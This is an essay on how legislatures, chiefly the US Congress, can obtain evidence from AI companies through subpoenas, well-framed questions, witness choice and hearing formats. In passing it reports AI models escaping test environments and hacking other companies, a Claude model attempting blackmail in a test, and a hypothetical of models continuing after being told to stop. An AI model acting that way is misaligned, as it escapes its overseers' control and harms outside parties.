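The law arguably gives a committee more power over an AI company than over the executive. A company has no executive privilege, so the main obstacle should be a committee's unwillingness to use its power. The statute that the Senate uses to enforce subpoenas in court covers private people and companies but excludes officials who assert a governmental privilege. Since 1979 the Senate has authorized several suits under it, none against executive officials.

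One of those suits shows that a determined committee can get documents from an unwilling company. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was looking into sex trafficking through Backpage, a classified advertising website. In October 2015 it subpoenaed the chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for documents, and he refused, citing freedom of speech. The Senate voted to sue in March 2016, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. In January 2017 the subcommittee reported, based on the company's own documents, that Backpage had edited adverts to remove words that pointed to crimes. The process took 15 months from subpoena to report, whereas the House spent more than two years getting a single interview with McGahn.

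Trade secrets weaken the argument only slightly. Federal courts have held that a private party cannot withhold documents from Congress under a law against public disclosure, because giving them to a committee does not make them public. Some companies even ask for a "friendly subpoena", which gives them legal cover to hand over material they had promised to keep confidential. The committee might then publish that material, since the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over their legislative work. A committee can address this concern by reading sensitive logs at the company's office or accepting redactions, though it has no reason to let a company redact the date of an incident.

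Security is a similarly weak ground for withholding records. An AI company cannot classify its own records, because US classification rules apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Work done for the Pentagon may qualify, but a log of a failed internal test usually will not. If the details could help attackers, the committee can still demand them and hear them in a closed session.

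Ordinary legal defences may cause a committee more trouble. Companies often have lawyers run the investigation after an incident and then claim that the findings are privileged legal advice. Congress has long maintained that it can choose whether to accept that privilege. In *Mazars*, however, the Supreme Court remarked in passing that recipients of congressional subpoenas have been understood to keep such privileges. It is unclear how much legal weight that remark carries.

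Executives can also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. They might well do so if their company's model has broken into someone else's computers. The company itself has no such right, and the Fifth Amendment generally doesn't protect the contents of existing business records. A committee that expects resistance should therefore subpoena the company's records before it spends months trying to make an executive testify.

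The Justice Department can shield a company as well as an official by not prosecuting. If the House distrusts the department, it can sue instead, though it has no enforcement statute like the Senate's and opponents may again contest its right to sue. Sometimes Congress chooses not to enforce a subpoena. In 1971 a House subcommittee subpoenaed unused footage from *The Selling of the Pentagon*, a CBS documentary, to check whether the network had edited it deceptively. CBS's president, Frank Stanton, refused. The subcommittee voted unanimously for contempt and the full committee agreed by 25 votes to 13, but the House sent the matter back to committee after members raised fears for press freedom. The House could have continued, since the Supreme Court has never struck down a congressional subpoena on First Amendment grounds.

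The argument mostly holds when an American committee wants documents from an American company and can wait about a year for them. It fails when the company is in another country. House rules allow subpoenas to people and entities "within the United States", which covers OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco but not the Chinese developer DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Parliaments outside the United States have the same problem with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are foreign companies to them.

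### Facebook and the British Parliament

In 2018, the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee was investigating disinformation when newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The committee asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to testify. He declined and in April sent his chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, later complained that Schroepfer had failed to answer almost 40 questions fully. Facebook sent written replies, which the committee also found inadequate.

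Collins warned that the committee would formally summon Zuckerberg the next time he came to Britain. British committees can order people to attend and produce papers, but they cannot enforce those orders against someone in California. Zuckerberg stayed away, and in November members of nine parliaments met in London to question another deputy, the policy executive Richard Allan, who sat beside an empty chair with Zuckerberg's name in front of it.

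That month the committee got better evidence from Ted Kramer, the founder of a small American software company called Six4Three, who was within its reach because he was visiting London. Six4Three was suing Facebook in California and had obtained internal Facebook documents through the case, but the court had sealed them. The Serjeant at Arms, the Commons officer responsible for enforcing its orders, sent a demand for the documents to Kramer's hotel. When he did not comply, officials brought him to Parliament and warned him that he could face a fine or prison. He then handed over the documents.

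The committee published about 250 pages in December. In a 2013 email exchange, a Facebook executive proposed cutting off data access for Vine, a rival video app, and Zuckerberg replied "Yup, go for it". Other messages concerned continued data access for selected companies. Facebook said Six4Three had picked the documents to tell a misleading story. That is a fair concern about documents from a litigant, but it doesn't account for the Vine exchange.

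The committee therefore learned things from one visitor's files that Facebook's deputies had not told it in months of questioning. But it was lucky that Kramer had the files and came to London. The threat that moved him was also rather weak, since the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. A British committee that wanted to question OpenAI or Anthropic today could summon staff from their London offices, but those staff may know little about an incident in San Francisco. Google DeepMind would find it harder to stay away because its headquarters are in London.

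### Invitations to AI chief executives

American committees don't have this problem with American companies, but they have still relied mostly on invitations. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 26 November 2025. The company had just disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to automate most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Three Republican chairs asked him, without issuing a subpoena, to testify on 17 December and to confirm by 3 December. They also invited the heads of Google Cloud and Quantum XChange, a small encryption company, according to the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025).

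*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee's official record, lists only one of the three chief executives as a witness, Eddy Zervigon of Quantum XChange. The committee went ahead with the witnesses the other two companies sent: Royal Hansen, a vice president for security engineering at Google, and Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities.

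Hearing from Graham instead of Amodei was reasonable if members wanted to know how the attack worked, because Graham probably knew more about that. But nobody could then ask the person in charge why Anthropic had set its priorities as it had. Facebook made the same choice when it sent Schroepfer, but in Anthropic's case the House committee could have subpoenaed Amodei and decided it didn't need to.

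The companies' contact with Congress in 2026 was frequent and voluntary. The April briefings went to the same committee's staff (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*). The witnesses at a subcommittee hearing on frontier models in June included a Google vice president and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI and Anthropic helped to found (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). In late July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*).

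By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. On 3 August the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked Altman for a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A week later Representative Greg Casar and 18 other Democrats asked the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule public hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. Casar and other Democrats also sent written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

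The oath was the least important part of the request, because a committee can swear in a witness who comes voluntarily and lying to Congress is a crime even without an oath. Casar's group lacked the power to call a hearing, which belonged to Johnson and the Republican chairs. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting productive and spoken of a light regulatory touch. When the letters went out, The Next Web reported no hearing, no subpoena and no sign that Johnson had changed his mind.

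Casar's party, the Democrats, won at least 258 of the 435 House seats in November, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). When the new House meets in January 2027, Democratic chairs will gain the power to subpoena both companies, but they will have many other subjects to investigate. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) named the Epstein files, Elon Musk, the Iran war and Trump's business interests as possible subjects. The incoming oversight chair promised to start with the Trump family's businesses, including its cryptocurrency deals, according to *'Lawyer up'* (Gioino, 2026).

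Democrats are willing to pursue private companies, including firms involved in large mergers and donors to Trump's White House ballroom, according to Semafor's *Democrats plan to investigate Trump through corporate America*. If they add AI developers, they should start early, because a House subpoena lapses when the Congress that issued it ends. The new chairs will have two years, and it took slightly longer than that to get McGahn's interview.

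## Preparing questions on a technical subject

A committee with subpoena power still has to know which records to demand and which witnesses to call. On a subject as technical as frontier AI, members may not know what records exist, and a witness may not know the answers to their questions. Much of a hearing's value therefore depends on how well staff choose the questions and witnesses beforehand.

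### Four reasons for not getting an answer

Suppose a senator questions an AI company's head of policy about safety and never learns that the company's models sometimes keep working after someone tells them to stop. This could happen for four reasons, and each calls for a different kind of question.

A senator who has never heard of a problem will ask about safety in general and get a general reply. To learn what to ask, she should put open questions, such as "What would you ask them in my place?", to former employees, academics and outside testers, early and in private. Her staff may not know what to ask either. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional aides come to him with "my boss wants to do something on AI" and no other direction.

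The head of policy may know the answer but not want to give it. An open question lets him choose what to talk about, so the senator needs to ask a narrow question about a single fact, which makes a refusal to answer obvious. The senator also needs to request the document that records that fact.

It may also be that the company's engineers know the answer, but the head of policy has never seen their figures. Pressing him harder won't help. The senator should ask who knows and by what date the company will send that person's answer. Better still, her staff can send the questions a week ahead and ask for a witness who can answer them. Otherwise the company can choose someone who will truthfully say he doesn't know.

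The last possibility is that nobody has looked. The company may keep no record of when people tell its models to stop. Legislators can get a witness to admit this, but questions cannot produce a number that doesn't exist, and a witness under pressure may guess. Someone has to run a test or start keeping a log, and a legislature may have to pass a law requiring it. Even a company that keeps logs may not read them in time, and AI developers detected some of their 2026 security incidents late.

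Representative Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, raised a problem of this kind at the 4 June 2026 hearing, which Hendrix transcribed. She said that most cyberattacks on critical infrastructure went unreported because the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had not finished its first mandatory reporting rule. She asked how Congress could make informed decisions about AI without knowing what was being attacked. The witness recommended better reporting and more resources for CISA, which was probably the best answer available.

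All four problems can produce the same reply, "I don't have that information." Two follow-up questions help to tell them apart: "Does anyone at the company have it?" and "Has anyone tried to find out?" If the witness says yes to the first, the senator can ask for a name. If he says no to both, she should ask what it would take to collect the information. He could be lying, but an internal document or a whistleblower could later expose such a specific lie.

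### Turning a worry into a question

In February 2026 an MP asked Britain's technology secretary "what assessment she has made of the adequacy" of the country's AI regulation. The junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied that AI has many uses and that regulators should mostly deal with it where people use it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Much of the text matched an answer he had given five weeks earlier, also on Parallel Parliament, including a sentence with a word missing after "frontier". The question allowed this because almost any paragraph about regulation can pass as a reply to a question about an "assessment". The MP could have asked for the date and title of the department's latest written review of whether regulators have enough power over frontier developers.

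American legislators ask vague questions too. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, and called for more government money for safety research, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Asking for opinions, as Crane did, is a good way to start a discussion, but a committee that wants evidence from a developer has to turn the worry into a question about something the developer can count.

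| Question | What the witness can still do |
|---|---|
| Might we be engineering our own destruction? | Offer an opinion |
| Could your company lose control of one of its models? | Describe the company's safeguards |
| Has a model ever carried on after someone told it to stop? | Decide privately what counts |
| Between 1 January and 30 June 2026, in how many cases did a model take any further action more than ten seconds after a member of staff told it to stop? | Give a number that nobody can interpret |
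| How many times did staff tell a model to stop in those six months? | Ask the committee to trust both numbers |
| Will you send us the incident report on each case? | Leave out cases that nobody recorded |
| For which models and dates do you have no records, or records that nobody checked? | Refuse openly, or say where the company did not look |

The fourth version defines the event and the period, and the fifth adds the total number of attempts. Twelve failures in 40 attempts to stop a model would be alarming, while twelve in 400,000 might be a minor fault. The last question also makes comparisons between companies fairer. A company that checks all its logs will find more failures than one that checks a tenth of them, so looking only at the count would penalise the more careful company.

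A percentage can mislead in the same way if it is given without a time period. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, told the June hearing that software makers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed using its Mythos model. That figure may reflect neglect, but it would be unremarkable if Anthropic had reported most of the vulnerabilities in the previous fortnight. No member asked how long the software makers had had to fix them.

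Legislators should also ask for one thing at a time. Representative Andy Ogles, the subcommittee's Republican chair, asked all four witnesses whether companies should treat the origin of an AI model as they treat the origin of software, and what a company should ask before letting its programmers use a Chinese model. The witnesses talked about regulation, the copying of American models, the shortage of good American alternatives and privacy law, but none of them suggested a question for a company to ask. If Ogles had asked only the second part, he could have pointed out in one sentence that they hadn't answered it.

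A precise definition can exclude relevant cases. A witness can truthfully answer "none" if every model that ignored an instruction to stop did so for nine seconds and the definition requires longer. The committee can reduce this risk by adding, "Please describe any case that came close to this definition but fell outside it." It should also show the draft questions to engineers who don't work for the company. Noveck (2025), who helped build a system through which the public advised US patent examiners, told Congress that the system worked because it asked people a specific question, which was whether they knew of relevant earlier inventions. A committee could similarly publish its definition of a failure to stop and ask the public what it misses.

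### Who informs Congress

Committees can get this kind of help only from people they decide to hear. *How Are Politicians Informed*, by Ban, Park and You, is the most thorough account of whom they choose. It covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 and sorts their affiliations into 18 types. Federal officials made up 25% of witnesses, corporations and trade associations together 15%, and think tanks and universities 8%. The number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak.

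Ban and colleagues also measured how analytical testimony was in House hearings from 1997 to 2016, by counting words in the transcripts associated with reasoning or seeking information. Officials and researchers used the highest proportions of these words. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official used roughly 32 more of them than an ordinary citizen did. The measure is crude, since an official can use analytical words to avoid a question, and it doesn't capture whether a statement is true.

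A committee's choice of witnesses depends partly on its purpose. When House committees were exploring a subject, they invited relatively more officials, researchers and corporations. When they were considering a specific bill, they turned more to trade associations, unions and membership groups, from whose reactions they could judge whether the bill would survive. When the House majority and the president were from different parties, officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and researchers' share rose by about 2. The drop in officials' share appeared mainly on subjects the president had made a priority.

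These comparisons cover hearings on legislation, so they may not apply to oversight hearings, where a committee often has to call the official or company it is investigating. But they suggest that committees look for political support as well as information. The chair makes the final decision on most invitations.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. At the first three, on how to regulate AI, five of the nine witnesses worked for technology companies, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Leach argues that senators adopted the industry's claims without its caveats. For instance, Altman said his company hoped to help cure cancer one day but that its systems couldn't yet do so. At the next hearing the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive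 uses". Leach chose such passages to illustrate themes, so they don't show how often this happened. A questioner can guard against it by writing down a witness's caveats along with the claim.

### What the June 2026 panel could know

Four people testified on 4 June 2026: Cable; Sandra Joyce, a Google vice president; Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum; and Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Each had some first-hand knowledge, but none worked for OpenAI or Anthropic.

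Sandra Joyce's group at Google tracks hackers. It discovered criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, and Google helped the software's maker fix it. In her written statement, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), she called this the only confirmed case her group had seen and said the group inferred that governments were doing similar work. Committees should ask every witness to separate what they have observed from what they infer, as Joyce did. She was well placed to describe attackers, but deciding whether Google's own models are safe enough to release is not her job.

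*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) explains that his organization runs a private channel through which its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, share information about threats. Meserole could therefore describe what the companies had told one another, but not everything each of them knew. When Representative Vince Fong asked about a strategy for American models that anyone can download, Meserole said he couldn't speak to the development of models. He also said the members had never discussed how to stop foreign rivals from copying their models' abilities, because they feared breaking antitrust law, so nobody had combined what the different companies knew.

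The forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole said he would not advocate particular measures. But he asked for clearer antitrust guidance, which would benefit the companies that support the forum. Cable also had a commercial interest. He reported from Corridor's own data that 13% of the code changes made by AI agents contained vulnerabilities, and Corridor sells a way to prevent them. His figures on Mythos came from Anthropic, so he could not vouch for them.

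Ramirez asked who would be legally responsible if an AI system guarding a city's water supply wrongly shut off the water, and what a harmed community could do about it. Guariglia, whose field is surveillance and civil liberties, said he didn't know. A specialist in liability law might have told her more, or explained that the courts had yet to decide.

Representative Seth Magaziner praised Anthropic for warning the government and other companies about Mythos before making it widely available, and asked what would have happened if it hadn't. No witness could say from experience how Anthropic had reached that decision or whether it had come close to deciding otherwise, which was the biggest gap in the panel. The panel was a reasonable choice for a hearing on hackers and defences, but would have been the wrong one for a hearing on what frontier developers find in their own tests. Some members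 may have learned more from the committee's private briefings.

### Expert help for legislators

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study new technologies at the request of committees. A board of legislators from both parties governed the office, which produced about 750 reports. It also helped committees find scientists and understand their disagreements. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House, which wanted smaller government, cut off its funding.

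Ban and colleagues compared two House committees that had relied heavily on the OTA, Energy and Commerce and the science committee, with the others before and after the office closed. In those two, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24% of its earlier level, rather than rising to make up for the loss. Two committees are a small sample, and the Republicans cut committee staff at the same time, so the closure may not explain the whole fall. But the result makes sense if committees need some expertise of their own to find outside experts and use them well.

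The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has taken over part of the OTA's work. It began doing technology assessments in 2002, and its science and technology team has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100 (GAO, 2025). In 2024 the team gave Congress over 90 technical consultations, by GAO's count. Kevin Kosar, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that GAO's work was "better than nothing" but did not fully replace the OTA. The agency as a whole is shrinking, and its 2027 budget request would pay for about 10% fewer jobs than it had at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to the government technology site FedScoop.

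The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has about 400 analysts and lawyers, according to the legislative news service Legis1. It is also short of AI specialists. In June 2026 its director, Karen Donfried, said $1.6 million would help it hire AI-focused staff and obtain its own confidential model, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). CRS had spent two years testing language models on bill summaries, and less than 3% of the results met its standards.

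Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but some other parliaments have kept or built similar offices. Germany's helped produce one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT's launch. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes short briefings for both Houses, which outside experts review before publication. An MP can learn what to ask from such a briefing, but won't find a company's unpublished test results in it.

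Fellowships bring in expertise faster than a new agency could. The Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress place technologists in Congress, usually for a limited time. Critics say that such programmes often have links to the technology industry. Kosar considers them useful on the whole but asks why Congress doesn't hire these people itself. Cost is a weak objection, since the last annual budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was $22 million. That is about $45 million in today's dollars, slightly more than Meta and Google together spent on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation says a modern version might cost closer to $100 million. Wilson (2026) made a more modest proposal to a House subcommittee, for a six-person team to train congressional offices in AI.

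Nobody seems to have recently measured how much legislators know about AI. In a 2016 survey that the Brennan Center cites, 24% of senior congressional staff were very satisfied with their access to nonpartisan expertise. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23% of British MPs felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Both surveys are old, and people are poor judges of their own understanding. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), Zambia's National Assembly more recently surveyed its members and staff and found uneven knowledge.

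The best recent American figures on AI use come from the consulting firm Penta Group, which surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025, and about six in ten used it daily. A chatbot can explain a technical term in seconds and point out possible gaps in a draft question. But an aide who uses Claude to prepare questions for Anthropic is relying on the company's product to suggest what the company should have to explain. The aide should at least try a rival's model as well and then ask a person.

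### Intelligence and defence

Legislatures have long questioned intelligence agencies and armed forces, which also know far more than legislators do and keep much of it secret. Congress has partly solved the problem of not knowing what to ask about intelligence. The law requires US agencies to keep Congress's two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures, so members should hear about a failure without having to guess that it happened. The committees' staff have security clearances and can spend years on the subject.

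Even a precise, well-prepared question can get a false answer, so it depends on an honest witness or on someone free to contradict him. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper, who had been sent the question the day before, said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified material that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could not say so in public. Most people learned of it that June, when newspapers published documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden.

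Defence offers a better model for cases where nobody has gathered the relevant information. In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon office to oversee realistic tests of major weapons and report the results to Congress every year. Members can then ask about test results that exist because of the law. Frontier AI developers face no comparable federal requirement. Two days before the June hearing, President Trump signed an executive order that set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. Ramirez pointed to a stronger Illinois bill, since signed into law, that requires outside audits of developers' safety practices.

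AI is in one way easier to examine than intelligence work, because outsiders can test a model once a company has released it, as the GAO has done with chatbots, but they cannot test a spy satellite. For models that a company uses only internally, a committee still depends on what the company chose to test and record.

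## Questioning witnesses in a hearing

Even a well-prepared question can fail in a congressional hearing because the member runs out of time. Each member normally gets five minutes for questions and answers together, and then someone from the other party takes over.

### How a hearing runs

U.S. House committees must, as far as practicable, get written statements from witnesses in advance and post them online at least 24 hours before the witnesses appear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*. Witnesses from outside government must disclose any federal grants and contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject and date from the past 36 months. They must also say whether they are directors or officers of an organization with an interest in the subject. An academic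 who sits on an AI company's board must therefore disclose that role, but this rule does not cover consulting fees from the company.

The chair opens the hearing by announcing its subject, and the ranking member usually speaks next. Witnesses then summarise their written statements, and members take turns asking questions. Each member may technically question each witness for five minutes, but according to the guide *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, committees usually apply the limit to the whole panel. The parties alternate, normally in order of seniority, though some committees call latecomers in order of arrival. Once everyone has had a turn, the chair may allow another round. Senate committees write their own rules but generally use five-minute turns too.

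After a hearing, committee staff may draft further questions for the witnesses, as the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* notes. Witnesses answer in writing, and their replies may arrive long after reporters have lost interest.

### What five minutes allows

If 20 members each have five minutes to question a panel of four witnesses, the questioning takes 100 minutes. A member who talks for half of a turn leaves the witnesses 150 seconds, or about 37 seconds each. A member who raises five subjects has one minute for each, including both the question and the answer.

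Senator Amy Klobuchar raised five topics at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, where Sam Altman testified with executives from Microsoft and the chip and computing companies AMD and CoreWeave. She asked about risk-based regulation, teaching consumers to use AI safely, false statements by AI models, sexual deepfakes and payment for news publishers, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

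Members sometimes run out of time just as they reach the hardest subject. *Congress Asks Better Questions* (thezvi), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes two cases from a June 2025 hearing of the House select committee on China. Representative Seth Moulton asked a witness, Mark Beall, what an international agreement on AI should cover. Beall discussed missiles and autonomous weapons, but time ran out just after he turned to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Representative Jill Tokuda asked two other questions before raising superintelligence, which left no time for a reply.

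Alternating between parties makes this worse because the next member usually has a different subject. A witness who gives a long, vague answer near the end of a turn may never face the follow-up. Committees sometimes give a member extra time if nobody objects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). Otherwise, the member needs another round of questions or a colleague who will ask the follow-up.

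British select committees usually divide a session by subject instead, with one member leading on each subject and colleagues adding questions. If the 20 members in the example agreed on five subjects, the same 100 minutes would give them 20 minutes on each. They could ask for a number, what it includes and what it was last year, and still have time to find out why it changed. Members of different parties must first agree on what they want to know, which is easier when the subject is late replies from the Foreign Office than when it is a president's conduct.

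House committees can similarly adopt a rule or motion that lets chosen members question a witness for up to an hour, split equally between the parties. They can also give their staff up to a separate hour, also split equally. A staff lawyer who has read a company's incident reports could then follow one line of questions for 30 minutes.

A professional questioner helps much less if questioning is still split into five-minute turns. In 2018, Republicans on the Senate Judiciary Committee gave their time to Rachel Mitchell, a prosecutor, to question Christine Blasey Ford, who had accused the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh of sexual assault. Mitchell had to stop every five minutes for a Democratic senator. At the end, she told Ford that no study recommended questioning anyone in five-minute turns.

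### Confrontation and information

People who call hearings theatre usually mean that members attack witnesses for the cameras and learn nothing. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande (2023) tested part of that complaint by checking whether members who confront witnesses also focus less on facts.

The researchers randomly sampled members' five-minute turns from hearings between 2007 and 2010 at which the main House and Senate oversight committees questioned at least one government witness. They trimmed the witnesses' replies so that raters would judge the member. A turn counted as informational if the member presented or asked for facts rather than opinions. It counted as confrontational if the member tried to make the witness embarrassed, angry, flustered or uncomfortable.

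Ten current or former congressional staff then compared the turns two at a time. For each pair, they chose the more informational turn and, separately, the more confrontational one. They made 1,565 comparisons covering 183 turns. They compared each new turn with the same nine reference turns, which put all the turns on a common scale. A statistical model converted their choices into scores. If two turns have information scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a rater picks the first as more informational is e^(a−b) / (1 + e^(a−b)), so a turn that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being picked.

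Turns that scored higher on confrontation also tended to score slightly higher on information, with a correlation of 0.136, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Eldes and colleagues call this small but statistically significant, though it is significant only by a loose standard, since the 95% interval runs from −0.001 to 0.272. The data give little reason to believe that confrontation brings out more facts, but they count against the idea that it crowds facts out, which would have produced a negative correlation.

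Sixty-nine undergraduates who compared turns under the same instructions got the opposite impression. Their choices gave a correlation of −0.915 between confrontation and information, so they treated confrontation almost as the absence of information. Five research assistants fell between the students and the staff, at −0.100. The non-experts contradicted themselves no more often than the staff did, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the difference.

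In 2008 Henry Waxman, who chaired the House oversight committee, asked Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, whether he bore personal responsibility for the financial crisis. Waxman cited official advice that Greenspan had not followed and quoted Greenspan's earlier testimony. The staff gave this turn the highest confrontation score of all and an average score for information. The research assistants also found it very confrontational but rated it well below average on information, apparently because they missed the facts in Waxman's hostile questions. They made the opposite mistake when Representative Darrell Issa politely asked an admiral how he liked a new ship, rating the turn above average for information where the staff saw a request for opinions. Voters who see only the angriest clips may therefore think hearings are less informative than they are.

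A large limit of the study, which Eldes and colleagues acknowledge, is that it measured what members asked or stated, not what witnesses revealed. A member can score well by reading out facts from a staff report for five minutes, or by asking an excellent question that gets no answer, even though the committee has learned nothing from the witness. The facts need not be right, since one example of an informational statement is a claim that the witness then corrected. The result therefore can't show that hearings obtain anything new. The study also covers only two committees over four years, and only hearings with government witnesses, so applying the result to AI companies takes some guesswork.

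Members confronted witnesses less when the president belonged to their own party, but they sought information no less often. More members spoke at hearings that included confrontation. Eldes and colleagues suggest that the chance to attack a witness may bring in members who then learn something, if only to avoid embarrassing themselves, but they did not have enough data to test this.

### Who grandstands, and why

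Park (2021), in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, studied a much larger set of hearings with a cruder measure. She used transcripts of 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016, with about a million statements by members. Online workers who had passed a test compared 3,000 short passages in pairs and picked the one that was more "grandstanding", meaning that the member praised or denounced someone, took a position or tried to embarrass a witness. Factual statements and requests for information counted as the least grandstanding. Park then trained a computer model on these choices and used it to score every statement from 0 to 100. The model's scores correlated at 0.70 with the workers' scores on 300 passages that she had held back from training.

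The same member grandstanded more when in the minority, by about 0.6 points when the president's party did not control the House and 1.3 points when it did. Park explains that minority members can rarely pass laws, so they use hearings to send messages. Ordinary members of powerful committees such as Appropriations also grandstanded more, as did members of committees on foreign affairs and national security, where the president dominates.

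These effects are modest compared with the typical variation in an individual member's score, which was about 4.3 points from one Congress to another. The average score rose only trivially over the 20 years, which suggests that hearings did not get much worse. The scores are relative, so they don't measure what share of a hearing is grandstanding.

Another problem with Park's scale is that it treats grandstanding and fact-finding as opposites, while the congressional staff in the later study found plenty of turns that combined confrontation with facts. Her workers had more training than the students, but they may have made the same mistake about questions like Waxman's. I would trust her comparison of the same member in and out of the majority more than her score for any single statement. The later study is consistent with that comparison, since its minority members were somewhat less informational.

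Grandstanding also seems to win votes. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) quotes Park's finding that members who grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress tend to gain vote share. She tested the idea further in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023). Few voters watch hearings, so members have to spread their remarks through press releases, newsletters and social media. The electoral benefit helps explain why members are reluctant to give their five minutes to a staff lawyer.

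Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) found in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* that hearings about problems attract more grandstanding than hearings about solutions or how a law is working. Media coverage can also encourage grandstanding. A hearing on an AI company's security failure would be about a problem and would attract media coverage.

### Hostility and deference in AI hearings

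In the major AI hearings of 2023 and 2025, legislators seem to have lost more information by being deferential than by being hostile. Members often treated the companies as experts on how Congress should regulate them, as Leach found in the 2023 hearings. Legislators have been angry with technology executives at other hearings, such as a January 2024 Senate hearing on the exploitation of children on social media.

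Altman told senators in May 2023 that the United States, or the world, should have an agency that licenses powerful AI systems and can "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". The analyst Peter Wildeford quotes this passage in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (thezvi). Two years later, the Commerce Committee's chair, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

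The wording of Cruz's question made any other answer awkward, because few witnesses would defend a process that the chair had just called heavy-handed. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and the governor had vetoed it, but Cruz said the bill had suffered an overwhelming defeat. All four witnesses answered his question without correcting him. A leading question from a friendly chair can therefore leave an error on the record as easily as a hostile one can.

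Other senators were friendly in smaller ways. Eric Schmitt of Missouri asked Altman for more investment in St. Louis. Tim Sheehy asked each witness to say in five words or fewer what the government should do to help America win the AI race. Such questions can help a senator write industrial policy, but they let the companies present their requests to Congress without having to defend them.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told the China committee in June 2025 that powerful AI, which he compared to "a country of geniuses in a data center", might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. He said America had to get safety right as well as win the race. Representative Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude model tried to blackmail an engineer in an invented scenario. Clark talked about the value of safety testing, and Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better".

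Mowshowitz praised much of Clark's testimony but accused him of holding back what Anthropic knew about the risks. When a member asked whether the law should require some outside checks on AI models, Clark said it was too early, because industry and government first had to agree on the tests. Mowshowitz thought he should have said yes. Clark's position is defensible, since Congress can't sensibly require a test that nobody has designed. But Congress could have required companies to accept outside testing and left the details to an agency, so Clark didn't fully answer the question.

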